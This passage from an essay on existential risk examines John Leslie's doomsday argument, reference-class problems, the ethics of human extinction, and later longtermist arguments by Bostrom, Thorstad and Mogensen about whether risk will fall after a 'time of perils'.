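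*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) is the most recent defence of the shift. It describes an observer, Alice, by everything she knows, including her birth rank. Only one person in history can have that rank, so a longer history does not give Alice more chances to exist. But the probability that a random human is Alice is one divided by the total number of humans, which gives the same penalty on large populations that Leslie used. This penalty depends on treating Alice as a random selection from everyone who ever lives. The paper justifies this by comparing her to the user of a computer program whose author cannot predict which observer is at the keyboard. Someone who rejects the self-sampling assumption could reject that comparison too.

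### Who counts as one of us?

The doomsday argument's conclusion is about the reference class, the class from which you imagine yourself drawn. Leslie thought that "perhaps nothing too much hangs on" the choice of class. People could count their much-modified descendants as human or leave them out, depending on which future interested them.

The choice of reference class matters for space colonization. If settlers evolve into posthuman species, as Torres expects, and posthumans are outside the class, a low total of humans is compatible with a galaxy full of their descendants. Leslie answered that the next few centuries would be heavily populated anyway, and that there was little chance that machines would take over human thought in that time in a way that would lead people to call the machines human. Bostrom replied in 2002 that many specialists expected machines with human-level thought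 within fifty years.

Bostrom also showed that a badly chosen class gives absurd results. One such class is everyone born either on your own birthday or after 2002. In early 2003 you would have been extraordinarily early in that class unless humanity was about to end. Leslie's remedy for such cases was to adjust the starting probability, since the chance of humanity ending in the week of your birth is tiny. But suppose that there will be people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA for exactly as long as humanity lasts, and that you give extinction before 2100 a starting probability of 25 per cent. The argument gives different answers depending on whether you count all humans or only those who know about DNA, and no honest choice of starting probability makes the answers agree.

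The doomsday argument gives very different answers depending on who is counted. An online essay, *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity*, uses Gott's simpler method, which assumes that half of all births are still to come, and counts all 118 billion people born so far. At present birth rates, that gives an even chance of extinction by 2919. A commenter on the essay counts only people who think about such arguments, who began to appear around 1970, and gets 2082.

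Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class does no harm as long as the class is at least as large as the group you are asking about. Their calculations for *Homo sapiens* and for the whole genus *Homo* differ only by the fraction of the genus that belongs to our species. That removes the problem if the fraction is the same however long the genus lasts. But with posthuman settlers the fraction would change, because a longer future in space would make ordinary humans a smaller share of the total.

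### Total births and future births

Ronald Pisaturo makes a different objection in *The Doomsday Argument and Self-Sampling Assumption are wrong*, pointing out that Leslie's starting probabilities concern the future. Leslie considered the chance that humanity would end within about 150 years, or roughly 20 billion more births, rather than survive and begin to spread through the galaxy. He then treated this as the chance that the total number of births would be 80 billion. But someone who did not know their birth rank would have no reason to pick out 80 billion, because Leslie had assumed that colonization becomes possible about 150 years from now, however many people have already lived.

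Pisaturo is right about this, but the argument does not need the birth rank. Suppose you do not know whether you live before or after the colonization of the galaxy. If humanity dies out first, you certainly live before it. If humanity goes on to have 80 trillion members, only one in 1,000 of them lives before colonization. Learning that you live before colonization shifts the odds toward early extinction by the same factor of 1,000, however many people came before you.

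Pisaturo's second criticism is that self-sampling requires the risk per birth to stay constant, whereas Leslie expected it to fall sharply once humans began to spread. Pisaturo gives the example of a species that has just built a defence against asteroids. Because its future is safer than its past, the present is probably near the beginning of its history rather than at a random point in it. A commenter, Manfred, objected that Pisaturo's calculation moves the date of the defence along with the present. If the defence has a fixed place in history, observers live both before and after it, and an observer who did not know the date could still be a random member of the whole group. Manfred's objection seems correct, although it again relies on imagining that observers don't know when they live, which Bostrom questioned.

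Schwarz's objection to the two-way choice between doom and a vast future is harder to answer. There are many possible totals between 100 billion and 100 trillion, and far more above them. If every total up to an enormous limit starts out equally likely, the argument makes each large total less probable than each small one, but there are so many large totals that a long future can still be more probable overall. Nobody has good grounds for that starting assumption either. Schwarz adds that birth rank is only one of the things we know, and that a growing population is itself some evidence of more people to come. Leslie expected one extreme or the other because he thought that humans who survived the dangerous period would be fairly safe, so his pessimism about colonization depends partly on that belief.

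### Working towards an unlikely future

In 2010 Leslie concluded that humanity's chances of galactic colonization "cannot be high", and that we should still "work to make them as high as possible". These positions are consistent because the doomsday argument takes a starting risk and raises it, so anything that lowers the starting risk also lowers the final one. If disarmament and better control of germ warfare cut Leslie's starting risk of 5 per cent to 2.5, the same multiplication of the odds that gave him 40 per cent would give about 24, so a cut of 2.5 points in the starting risk would lower the final one by about 16 points.

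If the doomsday argument applies at full strength, halving the starting risk lowers the final one only from 98.1 to 96.2 per cent, though it still doubles the chance of a long future, from about 2 per cent to 4. A person who accepted the argument at that strength would also have to expect most efforts to fail, for the same reason that the gambler should expect to lose. But they would have no reason to think humanity would do better without trying. Bostrom reports that Leslie hoped people who came to see the risks as greater would become more willing to reduce them.

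## How Leslie's reasoning compares with later longtermist arguments

Longtermists share Leslie's hope of persuading people to reduce the risk of extinction. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, largely because so many people may live in it. *High risk, low reward* uses a strong version of this view from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They hold that in the most important decisions people face today, the options that are nearly best overall are also nearly best for the far future, and do much more good in the far future than in the near future.

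The longtermist case for preventing extinction makes three claims:

1. Future people count morally, including those who will never exist if humanity dies out.
2. The risk of extinction is high now and can fall to a lasting low.
3. Reducing the risk now therefore has very great value.

Leslie accepted all three, although he never put a number on the value.

### Would extinction be a tragedy?

The claim about future people is much older than Leslie's book. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) apply the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick's phrase "the greatest of conceivable crimes" to the end of humanity. According to The New York Review of Books, the journalist Jonathan Schell wrote in 1982 that our species' self-destruction would be "a death in the cradle". A year later Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people might live if humanity lasted another ten million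 years. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a nuclear war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99 per cent of humanity.

Leslie had taken up the subject the year before Parfit's book, in *Why Not Let Life Become Extinct?* (1983). He argued that Earth would be "sadly underpopulated" if all life on it had died. Some of his opponents said that this could not be sad, because nobody would be left to be sad about it. Others said that an empty Earth would be better, because living can be nasty.

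In his notes to the article, Leslie objects that average utilitarians, who want average happiness to be as high as possible, have no reason to prefer a population twice as large if happiness is spread in the same way. He thought this a fatal defect in their theory, so he must have believed that additional happy people make the world better. He had also argued since 1970 that the world exists because it should. On that theory, a thing's goodness can be a reason for it to exist before there is anyone to want it.

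A reader can agree with Leslie about extinction without accepting that theory. It would surely be better not to create a planet of people who would spend their whole lives in agony, even though nobody would exist to enjoy having been spared. If the absence of misery can be good in this way, the absence of happiness can presumably be bad even when nobody exists to miss it.

In his notes, Leslie describes the philosopher Jan Narveson as indifferent to happy people who are merely possible. In Narveson's phrase, we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Narveson answers the argument from misery by arguing that if we create miserable people, they exist and have a complaint against us, but if we fail to create happy people, nobody exists to complain. In *On the survival of mankind* (1983), Narveson added that people who do not exist cannot take part in a social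 contract or hold rights against us.

The view that creating happy people is neutral has trouble comparing different happy lives. Suppose we could leave Ann uncreated, create her with a fairly good life, or create her with a very good one. If creating her is neutral, either life is exactly as good as her not existing, so the two lives must be equally good. But the very good life is plainly better. The philosopher John Broome has made an argument of this kind against Narveson.

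In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) avoids the problem with a restricted neutrality, on which adding happy people is neutral only if no other outcome would be better for them. Creating Ann with the fairly good life is then a mistake, while creating her with the very good life is on a par with not creating her. This view requires that nobody who exists has a worse life than necessary, and an empty world meets that requirement because nobody exists in it.

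Leslie's opponents can therefore hold a consistent position, and the evidence against them comes from particular cases. Parfit imagined that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years in a way that leaves them unable to have children, after which human history ends. Nobody in this story has a complaint, so Narveson would find nothing wrong with it, but Parfit thought that view deeply mistaken. Beckstead, Singer and Wage suppose that the Toba supervolcano wiped out humanity about 70,000 years ago. They find it plausible that the deaths and suffering would have been trivial compared with the loss of the 100 billion lives since. Their example is less persuasive than Parfit's because everyone who considers it would never have existed if Toba had wiped out humanity. Narveson can say that we are glad to exist without admitting that our absence would have been a loss to anyone.

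One can also regret extinction without counting merely possible people. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal point of view it does not matter exactly when humanity disappears, but that people reasonably want successors who will think about them and their work. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes other philosophers who regard humanity as something valuable that deserves to be conserved. But neither view makes the loss proportional to the number of future people, and longtermists need something close to that. On these views, a galactic future with trillions of inhabitants would not matter a thousand times more than one with billions.

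Leslie probably overestimated the practical danger of his opponents' philosophy. A 1% chance of a disaster that kills all eight billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is reason enough for large sacrifices even without counting the unborn. Counting them matters most when a precaution is very expensive or the danger lies several generations away.

Parfit thought the view that life is too nasty to be worth continuing was fairly plausible for earlier centuries, but he believed our successors could prevent most suffering. Leslie's case depends on a similar hope, since a vast future is worth having only if the lives in it are mostly good.

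### What later authors took from Leslie

Leslie's influence is easiest to document in the work of Nick Bostrom. Bostrom wrote his doctoral dissertation largely on the doomsday argument, according to *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile (Khatchadourian, 2015). A paper in Bostrom's *Preprint archive* responds to one of Leslie's thought experiments, about chances that differ between observers, and concludes that it rests on an ambiguity. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) cites Leslie's *The End of the World* on plutonium stocks, mass extinctions and the doomsday argument, recommends its fourth chapter, on the ethics of extinction, and thanks Leslie for comments.

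Bostrom's *Existential Risks* covers many of the same dangers as Leslie's book, including grey goo, the metastable vacuum and runaway greenhouse warming, but ranks them differently. Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the sudden causes of extinction and engineered germs fifth, behind nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence. He thought it misguided to put the total risk of existential disaster below 25 per cent. That minimum is close to the 30 per cent implied in Leslie's book, but Leslie used the doomsday argument to raise his estimate from 5 per cent, and Bostrom thought it a mistake to apply that argument to our actual situation.

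The two men also feared different outcomes. Bostrom defines an existential disaster as one that either destroys intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limits its potential. If humans lived contentedly for a million years but never developed the technology to become posthuman, that would fit Leslie's Doom Delayed, but Bostrom would count it as a disaster. In *Ripples on the great sea of life*, Beard and Torres (2020) describe the first wave of research on existential risk as transhumanist and techno-utopian, and longtermism as the second wave. Leslie also hoped for a galactic future, but he did not share the enthusiasm for replacing humans.

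Parfit and Toby Ord make arguments similar to Leslie's, but the similarity does not show that he influenced them. Parfit wrote in 2011 that we live during "the hinge of history" and that our descendants could spread through the galaxy if we "act wisely in the next few centuries". *Doomsday rings twice* describes him as echoing Leslie and Sagan. But Sagan had introduced the time of perils in 1994, two years before Leslie's book, and Parfit had written about the loss of future lives in 1984, so Parfit could have reached the idea without Leslie. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) takes the phrase about lacking wisdom from Sagan. Unlike Leslie, Ord expects growing wisdom, more than settlements in space, to end the danger.

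### Why the case depends on a later fall in risk

Leslie wrote in 2010 that we should make the chances of galactic colonization as high as possible. Bostrom had already proposed a similar rule in 2002, which he called Maxipok, that we should maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. In 2013 he estimated that lowering the risk of such a disaster by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives.

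A millionth of a percentage point is one chance in 100 million, and a hundred times a million lives is 100 million lives, so the calculation requires a future containing at least 10¹⁶ lives. Preventing extinction now must also secure most of that future. If another disaster is likely to follow in the next century, the expected number of lives saved is much smaller.

Thorstad's simplest model makes this precise. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits it to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Suppose that every century of human existence has the same value *v*, and that the risk of extinction is *r* in each of them. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and everything after it is *v*/*r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*. The value of the cut is therefore:

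*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

Cutting the risk by a given proportion brings the same gain whether the risk is high or low. At 20 per cent per century, survival brings an average of five centuries, and cutting the risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points. The gain is two per cent of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. At 2 per cent per century, survival brings an average of 50 centuries, but the same cut raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points, so the gain is again a tenth of a century.

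The result is very different if the risk is going to fall. Suppose it is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every later one. Surviving this century then brings an expected future of about 10,000 centuries, so cutting this century's risk by two percentage points is worth about 200 centuries. The table gives the value of the same cut, in centuries, if the danger lasts longer or the later risk is higher.

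| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1 per cent | Later risk 0.1 per cent | Later risk 0.01 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2.0 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

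Leslie's figures also give a large value for reducing extinction risk. A risk of 5 per cent over five centuries is about 1 per cent per century, and his long-run odds require a later risk of about one in 50,000 per century. Cutting the first century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 49 centuries. Nearly all of this value comes from the low later risk, which is the part of his view he argued for least.

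Expansion through space could make later centuries more valuable than this one. If settlers spread in every direction at a steady speed, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. Thorstad finds that if value also grows with the cube of time, starting now, the same cut is worth about 60 centuries at a constant risk of 20 per cent and 75 billion at a constant 0.02 per cent. Delaying expansion would reduce both figures. The prospect of galactic expansion therefore makes a low later risk more important.

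To go from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the risk would have to fall 2,000-fold. Leslie thought it would most likely fall because settlements spread, but they would help least against engineered diseases and computers, the dangers that worried him most. Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, and Ord expects it to acquire virtues such as unity and patience. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so uniting all countries would make such a country's government care about at most 20 times as many people. That could justify much more spending on safety, but a factor of 20 is far below 2,000.

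Thorstad has more respect for an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this can eventually drive the risk towards zero. But the danger in the model comes from consumption, while engineered diseases and hostile AI come from new technology, which may grow along with spending on safety. The model also assumes that societies spend their money in the best way, but governments have usually neglected these risks. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by managing the other risks.

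Thorstad's criticisms are good reasons to doubt that the risk will fall, but a longtermist can accept a lot of doubt. Suppose the risk has only one chance in 100 of dropping to 0.01 per cent after this century, and otherwise stays at 20 per cent. Cutting the present risk by a tenth is still worth about 2.1 centuries on average, some 20 times its value at a constant risk. A critic would then have to argue that nobody should base their priorities on such a small probability of such a large gain, which is a dispute about how to make decisions rather than about the danger.

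### Are we too important?

If the present really is a time of perils, we are also among the most important people who will ever live. *Doomsday rings twice* turns this into an argument against a long future. Mogensen measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference that any of their available actions could make to the value of human history. People can be important in this sense even if they do nothing or fail. The argument then goes as follows:

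1. If we live in a time of perils, we can change the probability of a vast future, and nobody who lives later will have so much at stake.
2. Suppose that 10 billion people live during the time of perils and that only they are this important.
3. If humanity dies out soon, after 100 billion births, one person in ten is this important. If it lasts for 100 trillion births, only one in 10,000 is.
4. On the self-sampling assumption, finding that you are this important is therefore 1,000 times more likely if humanity dies out soon.

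The same calculation as in the doomsday argument would reduce someone's confidence in the long future from 95 per cent to about 2 per cent. But Mogensen thinks the doomsday argument fails and this one does not.

The difference, in Mogensen's view, is that your exact birth rank adds nothing once you know that you are here now, because you then also know that you come before anyone who would exist only in the long future. Exactly one person occupies this place and time whether or not humanity lasts, and a random member of a larger population is less likely to be that person. Being here now therefore counts against a long future. This cancels the boost that a long future gets from the self-indication assumption, on which your existence favours larger populations. But knowing that you are here now does not tell you how important you are, so Mogensen concludes that your importance is new evidence,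 with no boost left to cancel it.

That conclusion does not seem to follow. If you know that you come before everyone who would exist only in the long future, you know that you are one of the first 100 billion people. On Mogensen's figures, 10 billion of those are important whether or not humanity lasts. Your chance of being important is one in ten either way, so learning that you are important is not evidence for either outcome. People who accept the self-indication assumption can then resist Mogensen's argument just as they resist the doomsday argument, and people who reject the assumption already had reason to worry about their birth rank.

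Mogensen considers several ways for those who find the argument valid to avoid its conclusion. One is to suppose that the risk never falls, which would make our situation ordinary. But at 15 per cent per century, extinction would be more likely than not within 450 years and more than 99 per cent likely within 3,000. Another is to suppose that the risk rises again in the very distant future, when the stars burn out. People then would face dangers like ours but would have far fewer future lives to save, so we would still be exceptionally important.

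Mogensen leans towards resolving the problem by doubting that we can affect the long run at all. Perhaps the world's institutions are so large and sluggish that anything we do to reduce the risk has no lasting effect, leaving us as powerless as the dinosaurs were against the asteroid. We would then be unimportant even in a time of perils, and our position would no longer be evidence against a long future. Leslie softened the doomsday argument in a way that has quite different practical consequences, because he thought that the future may not yet be settled, which leaves room for people to change it.

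Mogensen's solution preserves the prospect of a long future but gives up most of the value of working for it. If a whole generation could cut a 20 per cent risk by only one part in 100,000 instead of a tenth, the 200 centuries' worth of value would shrink to about two years' worth. Mogensen leaves open whether reducing the risk would still rank high among our priorities. Two more years for all of humanity would still be a large gain if the cost were modest.
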